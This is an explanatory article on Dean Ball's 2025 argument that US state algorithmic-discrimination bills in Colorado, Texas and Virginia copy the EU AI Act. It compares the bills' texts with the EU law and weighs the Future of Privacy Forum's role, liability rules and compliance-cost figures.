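# Dean Ball's "The EU AI Act Is Coming to America" and the Dispute over State Algorithmic Discrimination Bills

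## Ball's essays and the state bills they criticised

The American policy writer Dean W. Ball published the essay *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, on 13 February 2025. It concerns similar state bills against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, people in a legally protected group, such as a race, sex or age group. Ball argued that through these bills more than a dozen states were about to import major parts of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Earlier that week, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance had criticised the EU for regulating too soon and indicated that the Trump administration would not follow its lead. Ball applauded the speech but thought that state legislatures were following the EU anyway.

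Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. The Federation of American Scientists' short biography, *Dean Ball*, also lists him as a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He had earlier worked on state government as senior program manager of the Hoover Institution's State and Local Governance Initiative, according to the Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* page.

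### What Colorado asked of developers and deployers

One state, Colorado, had already enacted such a law. Senate Bill 205, known as the Colorado AI Act, passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its main duties were due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature replaced the act before they did.

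The duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" systems, which the act defined by their use. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, even if it was not the deciding factor. The act excluded spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and other everyday tools unless someone used them as a substantial factor in such a decision.

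Suppose a software firm sold a program that ranked job applicants, and a retailer with 500 employees used it to hire in Colorado. The software firm was the "developer", the party that builds an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. It had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This is a negligence-type standard, which requires the precautions that a reasonable party would have taken. The firm also had to give the retailer documents covering the program's foreseeable uses and known misuses, the kind of data behind it, its limitations, how the firm had tested it for discrimination and how a person should monitor it. It had to summarise on its website the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If its own testing or a credible report from a customer showed that the program had discriminated,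 the firm had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

The retailer is the "deployer", the party that uses the system. It owed the same duty of care, and had more to do:

1. Adopt a risk management policy that was reasonable in the light of a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
2. Complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. The retailer had to redo it every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification.
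3. Check each year that the system was not causing discrimination.
4. Tell applicants, before the decision, that an AI system was playing a part in it.
5. Give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data about themselves and an appeal, to a human being where that was technically feasible.
6. Report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

A company that complied with the act would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which gave private citizens no right to sue. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the policy and the impact assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. When Polis signed the bill, he complained of its "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators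 to simplify it before it took effect.

### The EU's risk tiers and the lawmakers' working group

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* explains that the law sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans uses with "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring and manipulation of people's behaviour. "High-risk" uses, such as recruitment, lending and medical diagnosis, are lawful but carry heavy duties. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the provider (the EU's word for the developer) must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, covering matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Deployers must monitor the system, put a competent person in charge of overseeing it and, in certain cases, assess its impact on fundamental rights. "Limited-risk"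 systems such as chatbots need only be identified as AI. The lowest level, which includes spam filters and video games, carries no new duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have a separate set of rules.

Ball identified an American group, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, as the link between Brussels and the state capitols. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank funded mostly by companies, convened the group. FPF (2024) described it as a bipartisan coalition of more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, who met to build a common understanding of AI and coordinate policy. Outside experts took part in open sessions, and closed sessions were for lawmakers and their staff.

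A steering committee of eleven chose the topics. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, a Democrat, chaired it. The other Democrats were Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. The three Republicans were Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. The eleventh member was Maureen Mahoney, an official at the California Privacy Protection Agency.

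The lawmakers explained their purpose in an open letter that the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, published before the 2025 sessions. They wrote that they had worked together since 2022 and expected Congress to do nothing. They wanted people to know when AI was making a consequential decision about them, and they wanted humans to oversee systems that make important decisions. They planned to release draft model legislation by the beginning of January, but said that a draft by some members did not bind the rest. FPF gave up its role in the group on 25 February 2025, twelve days after Ball's essay appeared.

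### Two essays on Texas

Ball first criticised a single state's bill, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), a draft by Capriglione. His essay about it, *California, hold my beer*, appeared in Hyperdimensional in October 2024. The title mentions California because its governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a much-debated bill on the safety of the largest AI models. After the veto, some people proposed that governments regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. Ball used TRAIGA as an example of this approach, which he considered among the worst ways to regulate AI because officials would have to document and risk-manage every new use of a computer, whether or not it was valuable.

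Ball's main complaint was about liability. The draft's definition of algorithmic discrimination included "disparate impact", the legal theory under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. On Ball's reading, a single case of disparate impact could force a developer to pull a system from the market until it had fixed the problem. He also thought nobody could tell which uses the bill covered, such as whether an electrician who used a language model to write bids for customers was affecting a consumer's access to a service. Ball expected many businesses to comply as a precaution and complete separate paperwork for each use, which the draft required them to redo twice a year.

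Ball made two further objections specific to the Texas draft. It created a Texas AI Council with power to write binding rules on "ethical" AI development and deployment. It also banned certain systems outright, including any capable of inferring a person's emotions without that person's express consent. Ball pointed out that every language model can detect emotion in text, so the clause seemed to accidentally ban at least one leading model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

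Ball had already made a limited version of the coordination charge in the October essay. Ball counted four members of the steering committee who had written similar bills within a year: Maldonado in Virginia, Rodriguez in Colorado, Maroney in Connecticut and, most recently, Capriglione in Texas. Only Rodriguez's bill had become law. Ball also wrote that FPF had drafted the core of the Texas bill, which FPF denies.

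Capriglione filed a revised version as HB 1709 on 23 December 2024, as Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) reported. Ball responded within days in Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*. The Foundation for American Innovation's repost of the opening, also titled *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025), is dated 2 January 2025. That date is consistent with Fortune (2025), which on 8 January quoted the essay as a blog post from the week before.

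Ball gave the new text some credit. Capriglione had removed the right of private citizens to sue, cut the explicit disparate impact wording and defined "substantial factor", which the October draft had not done. The definition was narrower than Colorado's because an AI output had to weigh more heavily than any other factor in the decision. But most fines had increased tenfold.

The January essay added Ball's reasons for thinking the narrowing would not help much. An employer hiring one person might use software to write the job description, place advertisements, screen out bots, filter applications, extract details from résumés, schedule interviews and set the salary. In Ball's view, each of these involved a "decision" that could affect someone's access to the job, so any company too large to count as a small business would need a separate impact assessment for each. Courts had long accepted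 disparate impact claims, he wrote, so deleting the words from the definition did not rule them out. He also argued that the bills made no sense without the theory. If only intentional discrimination counted, companies would just be certifying that they were not discriminating on purpose, and the required documents would serve no purpose.

The January essay also cited the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because companies adopt them worldwide or other governments copy them. Ball's October essay had mentioned the EU only in passing, mainly in connection with the list of banned uses. In January he called TRAIGA a great example of European standards spreading by institutional momentum. He wrote that America should soon pass some AI policy of its own, or European rules would fill the gap.

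### The February argument

By mid-February, when most state legislatures were in session, Ball listed twelve states with bills that he called substantially similar to Colorado's act. Eight had a single numbered bill: Connecticut (SB 2), Maryland (SB 936), Illinois (SB 2203), Nebraska (LB 642), Texas (HB 1709), New Mexico (HB 60), Oklahoma (HB 1916) and Virginia (HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act). New York (AB 768 and SB 1962) and Massachusetts (HD 4053 and HD 396) had two each. Iowa's bill had no number yet, and in California Ball expected both legislation and agency rules. In a wider count six weeks later, Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, found the term "algorithmic discrimination" in 24 bills and impact assessments in 21. The bills varied; Illinois's, for instance, let individuals sue and exempted only businesses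 with fewer than 25 employees.

Ball did not number the steps of the February argument, but it comes apart into six premises.

1. The bills share a structure and a source. They use the same mechanisms and often identical language, and nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one. Ball called FPF and its working group the "proximate cause" of the wave. He was more careful than in October, though: he now wrote that it was impossible to say who had led the drafting, only that he found it hard to see FPF as an entirely neutral facilitator.

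2. That source follows the EU. Ball's precedent was privacy law, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came first, several states passed laws of their own within a few years, and a profession grew up to write the assessments these laws required. He believed that the same community of academics, activists, legislators, lobbyists and consultants then settled on the same sequence for AI, before ChatGPT existed. As evidence he set passages of Virginia's bill beside passages of the AI Act.

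3. The bills impose preventive paperwork and negligence liability. A business would have to write a risk management plan, and an impact assessment for every covered use, before anything had gone wrong, and developers as well as deployers could be liable if discrimination followed. How far this reached depended on the words "substantial factor", and Ball thought nobody knew what they covered. New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms had shown the opposite difficulty: employers could escape it with a cursory human review, so advocates were now pressing for broader definitions. Would those take in an employer who sorts résumés with ChatGPT, or advertises a job on a social network whose algorithm picks the audience? Colorado's own task force had met for months and, in its final recommendations of 30 January 2025, still recorded "firm disagreement" over the term.

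4. The costs exceed the benefits. For the costs Ball borrowed a European think tank's estimate of what the AI Act would add to companies' AI spending. For the benefits he looked at known cases of harm and judged them too few or too easy to correct. He accepted that some were damning, such as a hospital system that recommended less care for black patients because hospitals had historically spent less on them. He did not think they justified bringing the AI Act to the American economy.

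5. Existing law already covers the harm. Consumer protection and civil rights statutes apply to a discriminatory decision whether or not software took part in it. What was new in the bills, on this view, was the attempt to stop discrimination in advance, where existing law punishes it afterwards.

6. Little time remains to stop them. Most of the legislatures would adjourn within three to four months. Ball also expected state laws to make federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, harder to achieve, because members of Congress would hesitate to take power away from the states they represent.

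Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who hosted the podcast AI Summer with Ball, shared the essay with his readers and wrote that this could be the most important AI policy fight of 2025. Ball ended the essay by writing that he was "genuinely uncertain" whether anyone could still prevent the outcome. He predicted that without a major change of course, AI would within a year or two be "the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history".

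## Whether the bills were modelled on the EU AI Act

Ball called the bills "importations of major parts of the AI Act" in Hyperdimensional and insisted that this was a fact, not a conspiracy theory. His statement rests on three claims that need separate evidence: that the bills resemble the EU law, that their drafters took text from it, and that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) organised the borrowing. Resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because two legislatures with the same worry may write similar duties without having read each other's work. Shared phrases are stronger evidence. Any copying between the texts would have been from the EU law, since the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, seven months before the Texas draft and ten months before Virginia's bill.

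### Virginia's exemptions and impact assessments

Annex III of the EU act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment and lending, and a system built for one of them normally counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four kinds of minor task that can exempt a system. One is a "narrow procedural task", and the law firm Freshfields gives the example of software that turns unstructured data into structured data. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) has the same four exemptions in the same order.

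| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Virginia's HB 2094 | What the drafters changed |
|---|---|---|
| "perform a narrow procedural task" | "perform a narrow procedural task" | Nothing |
| "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Nothing |
| "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", if the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review | "detect any decision-making patterns or any deviations from pre-existing decision-making patterns" | Dropped the condition about human review |
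| "perform a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to the uses in Annex III | "perform a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision" | Replaced Annex III with the American term |

Ball was right to say that someone copied the phrase "improve the result of a previously completed human activity", either from the EU act or from a text that had already copied it, since two drafters would not separately invent that wording.

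But Virginia's drafters left out most of the limits that the EU act places on the exemptions. In the EU, a provider can use an exemption only if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also document its reasoning and register the system. No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate them. A program that scores loan applicants would therefore stay high-risk in the EU whatever its maker argued. In Virginia, the maker could argue that scoring was a "preparatory task" for a human loan officer, and the bill in any case covered only decisions that no human had meaningfully considered. The four exemptions are Ball's clearest example of borrowing, but he quoted them without the European limits, and they made Virginia's bill easier on business than the EU act.

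Ball could have cited more similarities between Virginia's bill and the EU act. The bill required developers of some generative systems to make AI-generated content identifiable, with a lighter rule for "an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional analogous work or program". Article 50 of the EU act has nearly the same list but says "fictional or analogous", so the missing "or" in Virginia's version looks like a copying error. Virginia's definition of a general-purpose model also matches the EU's almost word for word, including the phrase "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

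Ball's comparison of the impact assessments is weaker. He set the six items of the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment beside Virginia's list and conceded that they were "not precisely the same". They have no sentence in common, but both require the deployer to describe how it will use the system, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 27* adds how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, adds the categories of input data, any data used to customise the system and the metrics for judging its performance. Ball replaced these last three items, which have no equivalent in Article 27, with an ellipsis.

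Ball also wrote that deployers of high-risk systems must conduct the European assessment, without mentioning that Article 27 limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The journal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* treats the assessment mainly as a public-sector duty. Ball wrote that deployers must write a risk management plan too, but the text that the Council of the European Union adopted assigns risk management to the provider. The deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and keep its logs.

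The retailer that used a résumé-ranking program would have had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's act but would not have to under Article 27. In Europe, it would probably have to complete a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to private companies generally. The state assessments are closer in scope to this older privacy requirement than to anything in the AI Act. This weakens Ball's claim about copying but supports his complaint about the burden, because on this point the states required more of ordinary businesses than the AI Act does.

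### The Texas draft

The evidence of copying is much stronger in Texas. Ball wrote that Texas had borrowed heavily from the EU's list of prohibited uses, and the October 2024 draft of Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* supports his claim. Article 5 of the EU act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices. Six have a counterpart in the draft: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, harvesting biometric data from the internet, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits. The ban on manipulation follows the EU text nearly clause by clause, from "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".

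The drafters adapted the EU's bans. Article 5 protects people whom a system might exploit because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Texas version adds race, color, religion, sex and national origin, which are categories from American civil rights law. The EU's list of sensitive traits includes trade union membership, which the Texas list omits.

The largest change concerns emotion recognition. The EU bans it only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Texas ban, which Ball thought would outlaw GPT-4o, applied "Regardless of the intended use or purpose" unless the person had consented. Ball found this provision the most absurd, but its breadth came from the Texas draft, not the EU Act. Capriglione dropped the ban before filing HB 1709.

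Ball's February essay stopped at the bans, but the draft also took text from the EU's ordinary rules for high-risk systems:

- Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Texas developer had the same duty in nearly the same words.
- Under Article 26, the people overseeing a system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Texas draft used this phrase unchanged.
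- Article 25 lists three ways in which another company can take on the provider's duties, such as putting its own trademark on the system. The draft had all three.
- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in decisions that harm their "health, safety or fundamental rights". The draft gave Texans the same right.

Some of the copied words had no clear function in Texas. The draft used "put into service" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence system", which the EU act defines, without defining either. Someone drafting from scratch would have had no reason to use them. The filed version, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, omits the human oversight clause and the mention of general-purpose systems but keeps the recall duty and the right to an explanation. Even the much narrower replacement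 bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, began with a social scoring ban whose wording was closer to the EU's than the first draft's was, although the ban now applied only to government.

### Differences in structure

The laws work differently even where the bills copy the EU act's wording. The law professors Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) that the EU act is a form of product safety law. Once a high-risk system has passed its conformity assessment, the provider must sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Importers and distributors must check for the mark. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, and private standards bodies write much of the technical detail.

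The Colorado and Virginia bills had none of this. They were built around a duty of reasonable care, which comes from American negligence law and is not in the AI Act. They also gave individuals more recourse. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the EU act has no individual right of redress, whereas a rejected applicant in Colorado could have corrected the data and appealed.

The EU act is also much broader. Its stated purpose, according to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), is to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It covers AI in physical products and general-purpose models. The state bills were mostly about discrimination, apart from additions such as Virginia's labelling rule and the Texas bans. In *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, the law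 firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon judged that Colorado's act and Virginia's bill both stopped short of the EU's comprehensive regulation and focused much more narrowly on discrimination that was already unlawful.

Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the AI Act could be adopted intact outside the EU, because it depends on so many other EU laws and institutions. The phrase "major parts of the AI Act" fairly describes what the Texas draft borrowed but overstates Virginia's borrowing, which was limited to one set of exemptions, some definitions and a labelling clause.

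### Privacy law and American sources

Much of the remaining text came from data privacy law. In *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that Senator Rodriguez's 2024 act "borrowed heavily" from it. The Forum traced many of the exemptions to the Colorado Privacy Act, as well as the test for a consequential decision, a "material, legal, or similarly significant effect". The Forum has an obvious interest in a non-European explanation, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon had also noticed that many of the exemptions track the state's privacy law.

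This explanation also points to a European source, because the wording shared by the Colorado and Texas privacy laws most likely comes from the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR, adopted in 2016, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Colorado enacted its privacy law, with similar wording, five years later. Texas's privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling that feeds a decision with "a legal or similarly significant effect".

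Ball's longer history, in which American states copied European privacy law and then did the same with AI law, therefore has some support. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, also lists California's 2018 privacy act among the laws the GDPR inspired. But a phrase that reached Colorado's AI law through a 2021 privacy statute is not evidence that anyone copied the AI Act, which was not final until 2024.

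Crum also suggests that governments can copy one another without treating any one of them as the rule-setter. When they face a new problem and nobody knows what works, they watch one another and take the pieces that suit them. Crum was assessing the AI Act's global prospects and did not study the state bills, but the idea fits Virginia, whose drafters kept the EU's four exemptions and dropped the conditions attached to them.

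The bills also drew on American sources. The Colorado, Virginia and Texas texts all refer to the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework. The definition of algorithmic discrimination, with its "unlawful differential treatment or impact" and its list of protected groups, comes from US civil rights law. Virginia's version also cites the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in an exception for private clubs. Ball acknowledged this American influence when he described the bills as EU policy "inflected with American center-left quirks".

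One clause in Virginia's bill draws on both American and EU sources. A system that followed the US federal framework or a recognised international standard, "or parts thereof", would be "presumed to be in conformity" with the related duties. This presumption is a regular feature of EU product law, and Article 40 of the AI Act grants it in almost the same words to systems that follow official European standards.

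### The Future of Privacy Forum's role

No one disputes that the lawmakers coordinated with each other, since their open letter had promised draft model legislation. Ball made a more serious allegation about FPF, writing that its role was in many ways "to facilitate the export of European technology regulation to American state legislatures".

Ball's evidence was circumstantial. He cited the bills' shared language and their sponsors' places on the steering committee. He also noted that FPF had a prominent presence in Europe, that its staff had written broadly supportive op-eds about the bills, and that lawmakers in the group had publicly thanked them.

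Ball's claim that nearly every legislator on the committee had introduced such a bill does not match his own list, which includes no bills from Alaska, Florida or Minnesota, the home states of four of the ten. The overlap is still striking, but the claim is accurate only if those four had sponsored bills that he left out. Membership of the wider group is even weaker evidence, since it included lawmakers from more than 45 states and almost any state bill would have come from a state with a member.

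Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), replied in a statement on 25 February 2025. He wrote that lawmakers had driven the group's agenda and that FPF had been a neutral facilitator. He also wrote that FPF did not work to import European-style regulation and agreed with Vance that the European model would not work for the United States. He defended the group as a way to avoid conflicting state laws.

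Polonetsky said that FPF had played no part in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group once led by Brooke Rollins, President Trump's agriculture secretary. Polonetsky added that Capriglione had described, at a foundation event, how he held local hearings and took comments from Texans as he drafted the bill. Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* also reported that the draft incorporated recommendations made to the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which Capriglione chaired.

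These accounts make FPF's denial about Texas plausible, but they do not explain how whole phrases from Articles 20, 25 and 26 got into the draft. A drafter can hold hearings in Texas and still copy from the EU act. This is awkward for Ball's theory, because the bill with the most European text is the one from which FPF distanced itself most firmly. If Polonetsky was telling the truth, that text got into the Texas bill without FPF's help. This could easily happen, since the AI Act is a public document that any legislator's staff can copy.

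Polonetsky offered only the general denial for the other states. He did not address the op-eds or the public thanks, or say whether FPF staff had suggested or edited text for the sponsors in Colorado, Connecticut or Virginia. Ball cited no drafts or correspondence showing that they had. Such documents could settle the question, but without them the claim that FPF organised the borrowing remains a suspicion.

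## Discrimination liability and the cost of compliance

Ball thought the bills would make companies liable for discrimination nobody had intended, and that they would cost more than they were worth. These objections did not depend on where the bills' wording came from.

Ball's January essay in Hyperdimensional considered disparate impact together with the duty of reasonable care. If a law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, a company that carelessly overlooks an unequal effect becomes liable for negligence, even if it never meant to discriminate. Ball compared this with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which applied the same standard only to models that cost over $100 million and harms above $500 million. TRAIGA covered models of any size or cost, and it bound distributors (mainly cloud computing providers) as well as developers and deployers. Ball predicted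 that AI companies would respond by heavily censoring their models' output.

### Unlawful discrimination and reasonable care

In October, Ball had written in Hyperdimensional that someone suing under the Texas draft would only need to show a disparate impact on a protected group. This was an overstatement, because the draft covered only "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that violated state or federal law. It therefore preserved the defences available under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. Under Title VII, an employer can defend a test that one group fails more often by showing that the test is job-related and necessary to the business. The applicant then has to show that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

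Capriglione, in *H.B. No. 1709*, shortened the definition to "unlawful discrimination of a protected classification". Ball was right that this changed little, since only an explicit exclusion would have removed disparate impact. Texas legislators eventually wrote such an exclusion. The law enacted in June 2025 has a higher "intent" standard, according to DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025).

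The duty of reasonable care would have been easier on companies than existing law in one way, because good precautions would have satisfied it even if the system went on to discriminate. Such precautions are no defence to a disparate impact claim under Title VII. The duty would have been harder on companies in another way, because a state could have acted against a careless company before anyone was harmed. Ball's term "negligence liability" describes the standard correctly but could mislead readers about the remedy. In an ordinary negligence case the injured person sues for compensation, but in Colorado and Virginia the attorney general would have sued for penalties or a court order.

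Ball's February essay also left out the protections for companies that complied. Colorado's act had a presumption of reasonable care and a defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations while following a recognised risk framework. Virginia's bill had a similar presumption, and a defence for companies that fixed a violation within 45 days of discovering it. Its penalties were at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was wilful. The fines in Texas's HB 1709 were far larger. Ball calculated that an employer that ignored the bill in the seven hiring tasks he had listed could owe between $350,000 and $1.4 million.

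Ball was right that developers would carry the liability too, although Virginia's bill added this late. Delegate Maldonado's bill, introduced on 7 January 2025, put a duty of care on deployers and distributors, and gave developers only documentation duties. A House committee extended the duty of care to developers on 27 January, as the text from the Virginia General Assembly shows. By 12 February a Senate committee had limited the developers' duty to risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", the same limit as in HB 1709. A company that sold a general-purpose model could argue that it had never intended or agreed to the model's use in hiring.

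Developers could already be sued for discrimination under existing law in some cases. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Mobley had to persuade the court that Workday was acting as an agent, whereas the new bills would have established by statute that developers owed a duty.

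### Who could sue

Ball thought the liability would be worse in America than in Europe because Americans sue more, "especially in states like Virginia and New Mexico", where he wrote that anyone could bring a case. He was wrong about Virginia. The House passed the state's bill by 51 votes to 47 on 4 February, and a Senate committee replaced the text on 12 February, the day before Ball's essay, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). The committee's draft, on the Virginia General Assembly website, gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the bill and ruled out any "private cause of action". So did the bill as introduced and the House committee's version of 27 January. *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the bill that finally passed in the same way.

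Companies still faced some risk of private lawsuits. Illinois's bill let individuals sue. Virginia's February draft preserved existing rights to sue, so a rejected job applicant could still have brought a civil rights case and requested the employer's impact assessment as evidence. Ball had warned in October that whatever deployers wrote in these assessments could be used against them. In Texas, HB 1709 called for social media platforms to make agreements with advertisers about the advertisers' AI systems. The Texas Civil Justice League, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, warned that a platform could still face a negligence suit if it should have known that an advertiser's system broke the rules.

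Ball also wrote that the state bills went further than the EU, which had just backed away from its own attempt to impose liability on AI. He was referring to the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that the European Commission, two days before his essay, had said it would withdraw. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI sue under existing national laws by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It would not have created a general duty to prevent discrimination, so on this point the state bills did go further. But the AI Act's fines for breaking its high-risk rules reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, far more than Virginia's $10,000.

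### Filtering résumés with ChatGPT

All of these duties depended on whether an AI system was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Ball considered whether the bills covered an employer who uses ChatGPT to filter résumés, and his answer was "Maybe!" The definitions are clearer than that, but they differ by state.

Suppose the retailer with 500 employees receives 300 applications and asks ChatGPT to score them. The manager might read only the 20 with the highest scores, or might read all 300 with their scores alongside.

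| Law or bill | Manager reads only the top 20 | Manager reads all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Covered, because the score assists the decision and can change it | Covered, for the same reason |
| Texas, HB 1709 | Covered for the 280, since nothing outweighed the score | Covered only if the score outweighs every other factor |
| Virginia, draft of 12 February | Arguably covered for the 280, since no human considered them | Not covered if the manager gives the applications real consideration |
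| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered, since the score alone eliminates people | Usually not covered |

Virginia's draft covered only systems "specifically intended" to make such decisions or to be a substantial factor in them, which does not describe a general-purpose chatbot well. The exemption for preparatory tasks might also have applied. The draft's definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an "employment context". The law firm Ogletree Deakins concluded that job applicants would probably still count as consumers but that existing employees might not.

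Ball was therefore right to worry about Colorado, where the definition covered almost any useful screening tool. But his account fits Virginia poorly, because the February draft was about as narrow as New York City's law.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a narrow definition can make violations hard to detect. The law requires employers to have an independent auditor test a hiring tool for bias each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules apply it only where a tool's output is used alone, counts for more than any other criterion or overrides a human conclusion. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered.

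Human review may also be a weak safeguard. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The manager who reads all 300 applications beside ChatGPT's scores might therefore repeat any bias in them, and only Colorado's definition clearly covered that case.

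### What compliance would have cost

Ball took his cost estimate from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had led for the European Commission. In Hyperdimensional, he misread two of its figures when he wrote that the AI Act would add up to 17% to a company's AI spending, and more normally 5–15%.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated the yearly cost of meeting five requirements for high-risk systems:

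- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277, or 17% of the system's cost. But companies already do some of this work and get better at the rest, so the researchers put the 2025 cost at €18,629, or 11%.

Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had already applied the 17% to all AI investment and concluded that the law would cost Europe more than €30 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called this grossly exaggerated. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The 5–15% range was the share of AI systems the Commission expected to be high-risk. Ball repeated the Center's mistake more than three years after CEPS had corrected it, and he seems to have misread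 the 5–15% as a compliance cost.

If a company spends $1 million on AI and 10% of that goes to high-risk systems, the 17% applies to $100,000. The cost is at most $17,000, or 1.7% of the company's AI spending, compared with $170,000 if the 17% applied to all of it.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Cost if the company meets no requirements yet (17%) | Cost after allowing for existing practice (11%) |
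|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 33% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 17% | 11% |

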